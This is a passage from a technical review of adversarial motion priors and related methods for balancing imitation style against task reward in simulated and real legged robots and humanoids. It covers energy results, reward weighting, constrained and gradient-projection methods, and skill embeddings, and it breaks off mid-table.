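Each policy in the 2021 experiments needed 100 to 300 million simulated steps, or 39 to 116 days of continuous movement at 30 steps a second. Training took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. The discriminator starts from scratch each time and trains alongside the policy, so a new task means repeating the full training, even with the same clips.

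Faster simulators have since greatly reduced training time. In *DAMP*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for a real 33 kg humanoid robot in five hours on one consumer graphics card, using an adversarial motion prior as part of the reward. Their loss has the same form as AMP's, with targets of ½ and −½ in place of 1 and −1. The body and the tasks differ from those of 2021, so the times aren't directly comparable.

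## Can a learned style reward replace hand-written rules on real robots?

On one four-legged robot, a style reward learned from 4.5 seconds of dog motion replaced 13 hand-written terms, and the robot used less energy than with those terms. On humanoids, engineers have since mostly added adversarial motion priors to their hand-written terms. The prior often improves the gait, sometimes greatly. But motion clips contain little information about motor limits, collisions or stair edges, so engineers still write rules for those.

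### A robot dog and 4.5 seconds of motion

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for the A1, a small four-legged robot. Their reference motions were short clips of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, which they retargeted to the robot. The task was to follow a commanded speed and turning rate. The reward had only two terms, the AMP style reward weighted by 0.65 and the task reward weighted by 0.35.

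They compared this with the task reward alone and with a reward that Rudin and colleagues had published in 2021, which has two terms for following commands and 13 for style. Most of the style terms penalize things like bouncing, tilting, large torques, abrupt changes of action, collisions and joints near their limits. The weights of the 13 terms range from 10 down to 0.00000025, partly because the terms have different units, but someone still has to find a workable value for each weight.

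During training, the researchers randomly varied the floor's friction, the robot's mass and the response of its motors, and gave the robot sudden shoves. This technique, called domain randomisation, makes a policy less dependent on the details of one simulator. The AMP policy trained on 4 billion simulated steps, equivalent to 4.2 years of movement, in 16 hours on one graphics card.

To compare energy use, they calculated the cost of transport, which is the mechanical power a robot needs per unit of weight and speed:

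$$\text{cost of transport}=\frac{\sum_j\left[\tau_j\,\dot\theta_j\right]^+}{W\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here τ_j is the torque of motor j, θ̇_j is its turning speed, W is the robot's weight in newtons and v is its velocity. The plus sign means that a motor absorbing energy counts as zero, so braking does not lower the total. The result has no units, so it can be used to compare robots of different sizes. For a 12 kg robot, roughly the mass of an A1, a cost of transport of 1 at 0.4 m/s means about 47 watts.

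In simulation, the three rewards gave these results:

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed: AMP | Speed: hand-written | Speed: no style | Cost: AMP | Cost: hand-written | Cost: no style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

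The AMP policy used 21% to 32% less energy to travel a given distance than the policy trained with the hand-written reward. On the real robot, it followed changing speed commands and steered through a course with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, the robot switched from a pace, in which the two legs on one side swing together, to a canter with a moment of flight, although nobody had specified when it should switch.

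### The vibrating gait

The policy with no style reward moved by vibrating its legs at high speed and hammering its feet on the ground. Escontrela and colleagues attribute this gait to errors in the simulator. A simulator approximates the force between foot and floor in short time steps, and fast, hard impacts are difficult to compute accurately. A gait that consists almost entirely of these impacts can turn the errors into forward motion that a real floor wouldn't provide.

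Multiplying the gait's cost of transport by speed and by the weight of a 12 kg robot gives about 690 watts at the slowest commanded speed and 980 watts at the fastest. Power rose by only about 40% while speed nearly quadrupled, so most of the energy must have gone into shaking rather than travel. The AMP policy's power rose from about 45 to 200 watts, roughly in proportion to its speed.

Yet the vibrating policy performed the stated task best of the three, staying within 0.02 m/s of every commanded speed. The task reward for forward speed is an exponential function of the error. At a command of 1.2 m/s, the vibrating gait scored about 0.98 and the AMP gait about 0.91, when the error is calculated from average speeds.

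The researchers judged the motion too violent to try on the robot, so they didn't measure how it would perform there. The robot might have moved more slowly or broken something first.

### Limits of the comparison

The AMP policy was 0.03 to 0.09 m/s too slow at all four commanded speeds, while the policy trained with the hand-written reward was too fast at all four. Both had an average error of 0.06 m/s. The AMP policy's slower speeds don't explain its energy saving, because its cost of transport hardly changes with speed. Even at 1.52 m/s, its cost of transport was lower than the other policy's at any speed in the table.

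A bigger limitation is that the experiment had only one hand-written baseline. Its reward gives the torque penalty a weight of 0.00001 and doesn't penalize power directly. An engineer who wanted an efficient gait could raise that weight or add a power penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a reward learned from a few seconds of motion beat one reasonable hand-written reward that wasn't designed mainly for efficiency, but it doesn't show that hand-written rewards can't do as well.

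Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot saves energy because it imitates a dog, whose gaits evolution has made efficient. That's plausible, but they didn't test this by training on clips of an inefficient gait. Almost any smooth walk would use much less energy than vibrating, and smoothness could also explain some of the advantage over the hand-written reward.

### What the prior adds on a humanoid

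In most later work on humanoids, engineers add AMP to a reward that already has many hand-written terms, then measure what changes when they remove AMP (an ablation). This tests what AMP adds to the hand-written terms, not whether it can replace them.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, did this for walking on the Unitree G1. Their prior came from 127 walking clips, about 14 minutes of motion. It made up only a tenth of the total reward, and the other nine tenths came from the task reward with its hand-written terms. They trained three policies with the prior and three without, then tested them on forward commands in simulation:

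| Measure | Without AMP | With AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport at matched speeds | 0.564 | 0.498 |
| Average speed error (m/s) | 0.110 | 0.256 |
| Episodes in which the robot got stuck | 0.02% | 15.95% |

These energy figures count braking as well as pushing, so they aren't comparable with the A1's. Because the AMP policies walked more slowly, averaging 0.86 to 1.00 m/s compared with about 1.23 m/s, the researchers grouped episodes by the speed the robot actually reached and compared energy use within each group. At matched speeds, the robot used about 12% less energy with the prior, but its speed error more than doubled and it often failed to make progress. The energy figures also leave out episodes in which the robot covered less than half a metre, which makes the prior look somewhat better than it was.

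Choi and colleagues attribute the tracking problem to slow acceleration. That could explain the larger speed error, but it seems to explain less fully why the robot gets stuck one time in six. The stuck rate also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across only three training runs.

The researchers' main proposal fixed part of the problem. They tilted gravity by up to five degrees early in training, as if the robot were walking gently downhill, and added some temporary rewards for making progress without wasting energy. They removed the tilt and the rewards before training ended. Combined with AMP, this method cut the stuck rate to 4.6% and brought the total energy saving to about 19%, although the speed error stayed at 0.244 m/s.

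On the physical G1, adding AMP to the ordinary training lowered the cost by 10% for forward walking, 19% for backward and 17% for sideways. Each figure comes from a single policy per condition and two to six passes across the floor. The robot also stood visibly straighter and swung its arms more naturally with AMP, whereas it had walked with bent knees without it.

The prior can matter much more on rough ground. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to cross stairs, gaps, boxes and platforms using a depth camera. In simulation, the full method succeeded at least 99% of the time on all nine types of terrain. Without AMP, the robot failed almost entirely at obstacles that required climbing. It never got up the stairs, over the small boxes or onto the platform, and it managed the large boxes 14% of the time. On the other five terrains, including gaps and stairs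 down, it succeeded at least 98% of the time.

Other groups found smaller effects on similar terrain. Shen and colleagues tested their humanoid on stairs, slopes and rough ground without a camera. In their simulator, the terrain gets harder whenever the robot covers more than half of the required distance, so the level it reaches measures its ability. Removing AMP lowered the average level from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs and from 5.89 to 4.32 on rough ground. Without AMP, the robot also walked asymmetrically in simulation, and in real-world tests on difficult terrain it swayed, lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together. The reward took longer to tune as well. The training signal that teaches the network to estimate the robot's true state from noisy sensors mattered more than the prior. Removing it lowered the level on stairs to 3.38.

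In *PRIOR*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) found that a different kind of prior had no effect on terrain success. They blended a few recorded walking cycles into a reference gait and rewarded the robot for tracking it, without adversarial training. In simulation, the robot crossed every type of terrain tested with or without this reference. Without it, policies tended towards fast, unstable oscillation. The average reward was also about 10% lower, but the difference is hard to interpret because the full version has extra reward terms.

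The rest of the reward probably explains much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues heavily penalise a swinging foot that stays too low, and Shen and colleagues reward time in the air, so a policy can learn to lift its feet without any demonstration clips. An ablation also removes the prior from a system that engineers built around it. They might have chosen different reward terms if they had never planned to use a prior. The 0% on stairs is good evidence that Zhu and colleagues' system needs its prior, but weaker evidence that climbing stairs requires one.

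### Which rules remain

On the A1, AMP replaced 13 hand-written style terms. Choi et al. and Shen et al. each kept 12 hand-written terms, not counting the two that reward following commands. Both lists include penalties on energy use, abrupt actions, collisions and joints beyond their limits. Neither group tested whether it could drop these terms, so some may be there out of habit. Still, there is reason to expect that a motion prior can't replace them all, because the discriminator scores poses and speeds, and many of the terms concern forces and contacts.

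Experiments that remove individual rules give better evidence. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses Cosmo, a humanoid built to look like a film character. Its head accounts for 4 kg of its 25 kg, and it wears wide protective shells. Retargeting ignored the shells, so the foot covers pass through each other in the reference motions, and a style reward learned from those motions can't teach the robot to protect them.

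The team therefore kept hand-written terms for holding the feet flat, lifting them high enough and not stumbling, as well as for smooth motion and commanded speed. When they removed either the foot-height or the stumbling term, the robot took faster steps that hit the ground with dangerous spikes of force. Giving the AMP reward more weight made the motion more like the clips and lowered the safety score from 0.72 to 0.68, though that difference is small compared with the variation in the scores.

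Cosmo's clips also needed engineering. Human recordings of a swaggering walk came at only a few fixed speeds, so the researchers added recordings of Cosmo walking under an older, model-based controller. Without those, Cosmo took rapid, ineffective little steps, and without a clip of standing still, it almost jumped when it began to walk. Some of the effort AMP saves on writing rewards therefore went into choosing motions. The final policy walked on the real robot, but the team reports no run without AMP, so the prior's contribution is unknown.

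*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied AMP to a task with a moving object. The robot, a 30 kg Booster T1, finds the ball with a head camera, walks to it and kicks it at the goal. The motion clips contain 76 seconds of walking and 30 seconds of kicks with the arch of the foot, which is more accurate than the toe. The reward has 16 terms besides the AMP term. Some score progress towards a goal, and the rest cover things such as falls, collisions, head movement and feet too close together.

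Two of the 16 are surprising because together they describe a kick with the arch, which the clips already show. One rewards sideways movement of the foot while it touches the ball, and the other penalises forward movement. They were probably included because a discriminator trained on body movement can detect the swing of such a kick but not whether the arch meets the ball.

A team using the controller won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025, a robot football competition, and then the World Humanoid Robot Games, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11 across the two. In a separate test, the learned policy reached and kicked the ball faster than the runner-up's rule-based strategy from every direction. The rule-based strategy took about 2 seconds when the robot was facing the goal and about 5 seconds when the goal was behind it. The learned policy also used a hook kick that no clip shows,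 pivoting on one foot and sweeping the ball round with the other. But the text reports no version without AMP, and the rule-based strategy also ran on a different walking controller, so the results are evidence for the whole system and don't show how much the clips contributed.

The clearest case for keeping a rule comes from *Hiking in the Wild*. Trained policies tend to take short steps and put their feet on the nearest edge, which usually works in simulation. On a real stair, the foot can slip. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that finds sharp edges in the simulated terrain, placed a set of test points inside each foot, and penalised every point that entered the zone around an edge. The penalty grows with how deep the point goes and how fast it's moving. They then compared policies with and without this penalty, with AMP in both:

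| Terrain | Simulation, with penalty | Simulation, without | Real robot, with penalty | Real robot, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 100% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.95% | 99.82% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 100% | 99.94% | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Success in simulation barely predicted the failures on the robot. At the deep gap, the policy without the penalty landed with only 21% of its foot supported on average, compared with 84% with the penalty. The motion prior made the gait look right but did not keep the robot from stepping on edges. Ten trials per case is a small sample, but the robot did better with the penalty on all three terrains.

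### Gaits that engineers train separately, or without a prior

The 2021 AMP character switched between walking and running without a hand-written rule, but robots haven't always managed this. When Zhu and colleagues trained walking and running together, their G1 learned a fast walk with long strides instead of a run. They trained separate policies with separate clips, and on the real robot they used specialised policies for stairs and platforms as well. The robot has to stop and stand before it changes policy.

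Speed on stairs is another weak point. *FastStair* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several controllers for Oli, a full-size humanoid. The AMP policy tended to stall at the foot of the stairs when commanded to go faster than 1.0 m/s, and had the largest average speed error. The paper's own method trains the robot with a planner that calculates a safe foothold for each step and a hand-written reward for moving the foot along a path to it. Using this method, the real robot ran up a 33-step spiral staircase in 12 seconds.

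Some engineers now decide for each gait whether to use a learned style reward. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers walking, stair climbing, goose-stepping, jumping and running on a real humanoid. Training used AMP for goose-stepping, where the goal is regular, stylised movement, but not for jumping. The paper argues that a strong prior would also make running too cautious. Its main comparison is between goose-stepping with AMP and jumping without it, so it can't separate the effect of the prior from the differences between the two movements.

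## What happens when the task and the demonstrated manner conflict?

Most systems settle a conflict between the task and the demonstration clips with fixed weights on the two rewards, so the policy can earn more total reward by abandoning the clips when the gain in task reward is large enough. Newer methods replace the fixed weights with rules that put the task first. These rules suit engineers who want natural movement without losing task performance, but when the demonstrated manner is a safety constraint, it must take priority over the task.

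### The price of leaving the clips

The usual reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and the style reward:

$$r=w_G\,r^G+w_S\,r^S$$

Matching the clips earns a style reward of 0.75 with an ideal discriminator, so leaving them completely costs 0.75 times the style weight at every step. It starts to pay when the task reward rises by more than 0.75 w_S/w_G. For four weightings in use:

| Task weight | Style weight | Cost per step | Task gain that covers it |
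|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 3 |

Choi and colleagues gave style a weight of 0.1 on the G1. The original AMP experiments used 0.5, those on the A1 robot dog used 0.65, and *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) uses 0.8 for another four-legged robot. If the task reward runs from 0 to 1, then under the last two weightings no gain in task reward can offset the style reward lost by abandoning the clips completely. Smaller departures lose less style reward, and Escontrela and colleagues count it as an advantage that their policies can deviate from the clips when the task requires it.

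In the AMP task of moving at a commanded speed, a character trained with equal weights on the task and style rewards would have to eliminate a speed error of about 2.4 m/s to make up for losing all its style reward. With a weight of 0.9 on the task and 0.1 on style, eliminating an error of 0.6 m/s is enough.

The difference in style reward between following the clips and leaving them also changes during training. As a policy moves away from the clips, clip-like movement becomes rarer in its own motion, and an ideal discriminator scores that movement closer to 1. Returning to the clips can then raise the style reward by up to 1, although leaving them lowered it by only 0.75. With equal weights on task and style, a task gain between 0.75 and 1 should therefore lead to a mixture of clip-like and other movement. With weights of 0.9 on task and 0.1 on style, that range is 0.083 to 0.111. Under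 either weighting, a gain above the range should lead the policy to stop using clip-like movement permanently.

These figures show which behaviour earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find it. The AMP characters that had only walking clips never ran, and they earned 46% of the maximum task reward. At a command of 5 m/s, a character walking at 1.5 m/s has a task reward of 0.05, so running at full speed would have gained more task reward than it lost in style reward. A gait halfway between a walk and a run loses style reward before it gains much speed, which may be why trial and error never led to running.

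Engineers usually set the weights by hand, and a bad choice usually means training again from the start. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) adjusted the ratio manually before training in its tool-use experiments. *Learning Martial Arts Motion Skills for Animating Opponents in VR Sparring Games* (2026) still uses the plain weighted sum.

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the retraining by making the weights an input to the policy. It balances seven terms of a tracking reward, such as joint angles, velocity and smoothness, rather than style and task. Each training episode uses a random set of weights that add up to 1, and the policy learns to act well under any such set. One network then covers the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no reward can rise without another falling. An engineer can change the weights after training and see the effect immediately. Alegre and colleagues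 used this to transfer dynamic motions to a real robot, where smoothness typically needs much more weight than in simulation. Searching for weights is much faster with this method, but someone still has to decide how much task performance to give up for a better-looking movement.

### A floor under task performance

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, let the designer set a minimum level of task performance instead of a weight. Their method, ConsMimic, looks for the best style among policies that do nearly as well on the task as the best policy so far:

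$$\max_\pi\; v^S(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^G(\pi)\ge\alpha\,v^{G*}$$

Here v^S and v^G are the policy's expected style and task returns, v^{G*} is the best task return so far, and α is a fraction the designer chooses. If the best task return is 100 and α is 0.9, the floor on the task return is 90.

To train a policy under this constraint, they add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

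$$\mathcal{L}=v^S(\pi)+\lambda\left(v^G(\pi)-\alpha\,v^{G*}\right)$$

Training adjusts this Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the weight of the task relative to style. If the task return is 85, below the floor, λ rises and the task counts for more. If the return is 95, above it, λ falls and style counts for more. ConsMimic therefore lets the designer choose the acceptable task performance and finds the weight during training, whereas a weighted sum requires the designer to fix the weight first and see afterwards how well the task was performed.

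An unbounded multiplier can make training unstable, so Wen and colleagues pass λ through a sigmoid and use the result, σ(λ), to mix two advantages. An advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Separate networks provide the estimates for task and style, and the policy learns from

$$A=\sigma(\lambda)\,A^G+\left(1-\sigma(\lambda)\right)A^S$$

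As written, the method keeps λ at or above 0, where the sigmoid is at least one half, so the task always gets at least half the weight.

The best possible task return isn't known in advance, so training begins with a warm-up phase on the task alone, and the average return at the end sets the first value of v^{G*}. Whenever the policy later does better, the higher return replaces this value, so the floor never falls. One lucky measurement could leave it too high, although an α below 1 allows some slack.

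Wen and colleagues tested ConsMimic on six simulated tasks with poorly matched demonstrations. A Franka robot arm had to reach a target efficiently, but its demonstration followed a wavy path. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had to move forwards or sideways, but its clips mostly showed a forward trot. GR1, a humanoid, had to cross flat ground, stairs and stepping stones using clips recorded on flat ground. Baselines included training on the task alone and with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

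With the fixed weight of 0.5, the humanoid imitated the clips most closely but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. ConsMimic kept the task reward close to that of task-only training and imitated the clips better than any other method that could do the task. On the robot arm, lowering α brought the motion closer to the demonstration. At 1.0 the arm did not follow the demonstration, at 0.9 it kept some of the wave, and at 0.8 it followed the demonstration fully while still meeting the minimum task reward.

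On a real ANYmal, the ConsMimic policy used 14.5% less mechanical energy than the task-only policy, 1,143 joules compared with 1,337. The saving is uncertain because the robot made only eight round trips and the standard deviations were 450 and 515 joules. The test also didn't include a fixed-weight policy, so even a clear saving would show the value of the clips rather than of the constraint.

In simulation, poorly matched clips also sometimes caused policies to repeat one part of the walking cycle instead of the whole cycle. Wen and colleagues added a mirror image of every transition to the discriminator's data and averaged the style reward over the original and mirrored versions. On stairs, this raised a measure of symmetry from 0.74 to 0.81.

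The floor applies to average performance, so with α at 0.9, a robot could meet it by walking perfectly in nine episodes out of ten and falling at the first step in the tenth. The method also doesn't separate the demonstrations' useful features from the harmful ones, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Removing the conflict from each update

Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Centric Policy Optimization from Misaligned Motion Priors*, deal with the conflict at each training update. The task gradient, g_G, is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the task return fastest, and the style gradient, g_S, is the equivalent for style. The two conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small step along the style gradient then lowers the task return.

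Their method, Task-Centric Motion Priors, starts from this problem: find the step Δ that improves style most without lowering the task return.

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g_S\cdot\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_G\cdot\Delta\ge 0,\quad \|\Delta\|\le\epsilon$$

The solution follows from geometry. If the gradients don't conflict, a step along g_S already satisfies the constraint, and no other step of that length improves style as much. If they do conflict, the best step lies on the boundary, where g_G · Δ = 0. It points along what remains of the style gradient after removing the part that opposes the task:

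$$\Delta\;\propto\; g_S-\frac{g_S\cdot g_G}{\|g_G\|^2}\,g_G$$

If a network has two parameters, a task gradient of (1, 0) and a style gradient of (−2, 2), the inner product of the gradients is −2 and the formula gives (0, 2). This removes the style gradient's first component, which opposes the task gradient, and keeps the second.

This solution never tries to improve the task. It follows the style gradient when the two agree and leaves the task return unchanged when they conflict, so a policy that starts out bad at its task could stay bad. The paper's own formulas differ from this solution and from one another. The main text mixes the two gradients with the weights that make the combined vector as short as possible. A proof in the appendix swaps those weights. A later proof adds the whole task gradient to the remaining style gradient, with an adjustable factor that the table below sets to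 1. For the two-parameter example, a step of length 1 changes the returns at these rates:

| Rule | Task | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | −0.45 | 2.68 |
| Exact solution of the stated problem | 0 | 2.00 |
| Formula in the main text | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Same formula with the weights swapped | −0.65 | 2.82 |
| Task gradient plus remaining style gradient | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The main text's formula protects the task and style equally. Exchanging the two gradients gives the same step, and in a conflict both returns rise at the same rate. With the weights swapped, the task return falls, which the method should prevent. The last rule fits the stated aim best because the task always advances and style affects the step only where it doesn't interfere with the task. The paper's algorithm uses the main text's formula, so its results probably come from a rule that gives the task no priority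 over style. The algorithm computes the weights once per round of training and keeps them for all the updates in that round.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with a simulated G1. The task returns for five of them, comparable only within a row, were:

| Task | Task only | AMP, medium | AMP, full | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural walking | 293 | 218 | 122 | 320 |
| Dog-like gait | 360 | 305 | 57 | 375 |
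| Navigation | 8.7 | 5.7 | −54 | 11.8 |
| Punching a target | 23.1 | 10.8 | −62 | 20.9 |
| Knee-walking | 282 | 268 | 91 | 320 |

The new method achieved a higher task return than AMP on all eight tasks. It also beat task-only training on four tasks and came slightly below it on the other four. Its style scores never exceeded medium-strength AMP's and were up to 14% lower. On knee-walking, which the paper classes as severely mismatched, the style scores were 96 for the new method, 98 for medium AMP and 133 for full AMP.

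These results are weaker evidence that mismatched clips are what harms AMP. Compared with task-only training, medium-strength AMP lost 26% of the task return on natural walking, where the clips suited the task, and only 5% on knee-walking. Full-strength AMP did badly on every task, so the weight may simply have been too high. The main comparison includes no lower setting, so it is unclear how well a carefully tuned weight would do. Task-only training also fell short of the best possible return on knee-walking, reaching 282 compared with the new method's 320. The clips probably helped the search there as well as shaping the movement.

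### Can a fixed weighting keep the task optimum?

Zheng and colleagues also present a theorem against fixed weights. They assume that every policy with the highest possible task return differs from the demonstrations by at least some fixed amount, and conclude that none of these policies maximizes any fixed weighting of task and style. In the proof, they compare a task-optimal policy with one that has better style, and argue that the second scores higher if its style gain is large enough. But the assumption doesn't guarantee that any policy offers such a large gain.

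A robot that can either hop or walk provides a counterexample. Suppose the clips show only walking, but the task reward is 1 for hopping and 0 for walking. A policy that always hops is optimal for the task but has a style reward of 0, while one that always walks has a style reward of 0.75. With a task weight of 0.6 and a style weight of 0.4, hopping scores 0.6 and walking 0.3, so maximizing the weighted sum gives the task optimum.

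Allowing the policy to mix hopping and walking doesn't make the theorem hold. The style reward for a walking step is at most 1, so a policy that hops for a share q of the time scores at most 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is below 0.6 unless the robot always hops.

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* that a penalty for departing from imperfect demonstrations shifts the optimum when a slight change to the task-optimal policy would bring it closer to the demonstrations. The task return is nearly flat at its peak, so this change barely reduces it while bringing the style of the motion somewhat closer to the demonstrations.

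A fixed weighting of task and style rewards can miss the task optimum only slightly. Suppose a robot walking at speed v has a task reward of 1 − (v − 1.2)² and a style reward of 1 − (v − 1)². With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its best speed is 1.18 m/s instead of 1.2, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

### Practising the clip and the goal separately

In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026) train one policy on two kinds of episode instead of adding the style and task rewards together. In imitation episodes, the robot starts close to a pose from the clip and earns a reward for tracking the clip. In goal episodes, it starts somewhere else, receives a random target position and earns a reward for reaching it, but none for tracking the clip. Both kinds also penalize jerky or strained movement and give a small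 reward for staying upright.

The policy receives only the robot's state and the target, not the clip or the episode type, so it has to act the same way in situations that occur in both imitation and goal episodes. Training starts with mostly imitation episodes and a simulated force that helps hold the robot in position. As tracking improves, the force fades and goal episodes become more frequent.

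Wang and colleagues taught a G1 three skills, each from a single video of a person: walking up to a box and jumping onto it, walking up and climbing onto it, and climbing down. When they varied the starting position and direction beyond the nominal conditions, the success rates in simulation were:

| Training | Walk and jump | Walk and climb | Climb down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking the clip | 17% | 57% | 90% |
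| Task reward only, hand-tuned | 54% | 53% | 91% |
| Both kinds of episode | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Without goal episodes | 27% | 53% | 70% |
| Without imitation episodes | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Both kinds, but no gradual shift | 0% | 0% | 69% |

The tracking policy often failed because it moved the robot back toward the recorded path. If the robot started too close to the box, it would suddenly jump backwards. The policy with only a task reward often reached the top of the box in about 2 seconds, whereas the clips took about 10, and it got down by jumping straight off. On the real robot, the jointly trained policy adapted by skipping the walk when the box was near and leading with either leg.

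This approach doesn't remove the trade-off. The proportion of imitation episodes now controls it in place of the style weight, because both kinds of episode train the same network. In goal episodes, the robot isn't penalized for moving unlike the clip. Any natural movement there is carried over from imitation, and no reward maintains it in situations far from the clip. The joint angles were 17% to 96% further from the clip than with tracking, although some of that difference is necessary because a robot that starts elsewhere has to move differently.

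### Which objective should come first?

All these methods aim to keep the demonstrations from harming task performance, as does other recent work. The context-aware prior of Mo and colleagues reduces the conflict at its source. *APC-RL* (2026) presents an agent that learns to bypass demonstrations when they don't fit the task. In one experiment, the agent had demonstrations for one of four goals and had to reach the other three, and it still did better than an agent trained from scratch.

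This priority makes sense when natural movement is a bonus. A safety constraint, however, is meant to limit the agent to acceptable means even when other means would work better. If no acceptable means achieves the goal, the agent should fall short of it.

Reversing the priority is easy on paper. In Task-Centric Motion Priors, engineers would remove from the task gradient whatever opposes style. In ConsMimic, they would maximise the task return subject to a limit on distance from the demonstrations:

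$$\max_\pi\; v^G(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\mu_\pi,\mu_E)\le d$$

Here μ_π and μ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrator, D measures the distance between them, and d is the tolerance.

Jing and colleagues used this form in 2019 on six simulated control tasks, with one imperfect demonstration for each. On the hardest, a four-legged body called Ant, the demonstration scored 1,942 and their agent scored 2,646. An agent trained with the same distance as a penalty scored −3,711, or −117 when the penalty faded during training. The constraint was only temporary, because they increased the tolerance in every round so that a poor demonstration would not hold the agent back. At a growth rate of 0.2% per round, one of the settings they tried, the tolerance doubles about every 350 rounds. A safety constraint would need a fixed tolerance, despite the loss of performance.

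A fixed tolerance also needs a fixed measure of distance, but AMP measures distance with a discriminator that changes throughout training. Engineers could freeze the discriminator, but the policy might then learn to exploit its mistakes.

Limiting the average style reward isn't enough either. If a designer requires an average of at least 0.675, which is 90% of the value for a perfect match, then with an ideal discriminator a policy can still spend 14% of its time on movements that no clip contains. If those movements help with the task, training will tend to push their share up to that 14%. A stricter rule would limit each movement separately or impose a penalty that grows without bound.

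The limit would also have to apply after training. Wang and colleagues describe their reference motion as a way to shape behaviour "rather than a deployment-time constraint", and the same is true of the style rewards in AMP and ConsMimic. The discriminator stops running when training ends, so nothing checks whether the robot still moves like the clips. Enforcing the limit then would require a separate monitor that can stop or override the policy.

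Even with such a monitor, the clips would have to cover everything the agent is allowed to do. Under a strict style-first rule, the GR1 humanoid, trained with clips from flat ground, might have to refuse the stairs. With a fixed style weight of 0.5, it failed on them, and Wen and colleagues counted that as a failure of the method. Whether it should refuse depends on why the clips contain no stairs. The designers may consider stairs dangerous, or they may never have recorded any, and the discriminator's training data would be the same either way.

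## What changes when the prior is built into the controller instead of the reward?

A low-level controller learned from motion clips keeps running for as long as the character or robot moves, whereas a discriminator is used only during training. The high-level policy that performs the task can only send this controller short numerical codes, so it cannot learn a movement that no code produces, however large the task reward. In practice, this keeps movement fairly natural even under strong pressure from the task, but unfamiliar codes and rapid switching between codes can both produce movement unlike the clips.

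### Training a controller that takes codes

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ASE* (short for adversarial skill embeddings), trained such a controller for a simulated gladiator with a sword and shield. They used 187 unlabelled clips, about 30 minutes of motion. The low-level controller π receives the character's state s and a code z, and training maximises

$$-D_{\mathrm{JS}}\left(d^{\pi}(s,s')\,\|\,d^{M}(s,s')\right)+\beta\,I(s,s';z)$$

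The left-hand term is the familiar adversarial one, applied to all codes together. With this term alone, the controller could ignore the code or produce only a few easy movements. The term I is the mutual information between code and movement, or how much an observer could learn about the code by watching the character. If training uses four codes equally often, the mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39, when each code produces a distinct movement, and 0 when all four produce the same idle stance.

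Neither term is easy to compute, so the reward at each step uses two networks as stand-ins:

$$r=-\ln\left(1-D(s,s')\right)+\beta\,\ln q(z\mid s,s')$$

D is the discriminator, and q is an encoder that predicts the code from the movement. The controller receives a higher reward when its movement resembles the recorded motion and when the encoder predicts the code correctly. Another term in the loss trains the controller to produce actions that differ more when the codes are further apart. When Peng and colleagues removed both the encoder reward and this term, a large share of random codes produced movement that best matched a single clip of someone standing idle.

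Each number in the code is often drawn from a bell curve, which puts no limit on the code's length. With 32 numbers, nearly all codes seen in training would have a length near 5.7, but a high-level policy could later output a code of length 50, which the controller was never trained to handle. Peng and colleagues therefore put all codes on the surface of a sphere, so every code has length 1.

Training took ten days on one graphics card and covered 10 billion steps, or about ten years of simulated movement. The character started a tenth of the episodes in a heap on the floor, so the controller also learned to get up, even though none of the clips showed this. In a later test, it recovered from all 500 falls, sometimes with spins and flips that a person would be unlikely to use.

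### Learning a task by choosing codes

The high-level policy picks a code six times a second, and the controller turns these codes into 30 actions a second. Exploration becomes much easier because random codes make the character walk, turn or swing the sword, whereas random joint commands topple it within a few steps. Trial and error therefore starts from movements that might be useful.

Peng and colleagues compared the result with policies trained from scratch on each task, without clips. Returns run from 0 to 1:

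| Task | From scratch | ASE | ASE without the encoder's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword tip | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
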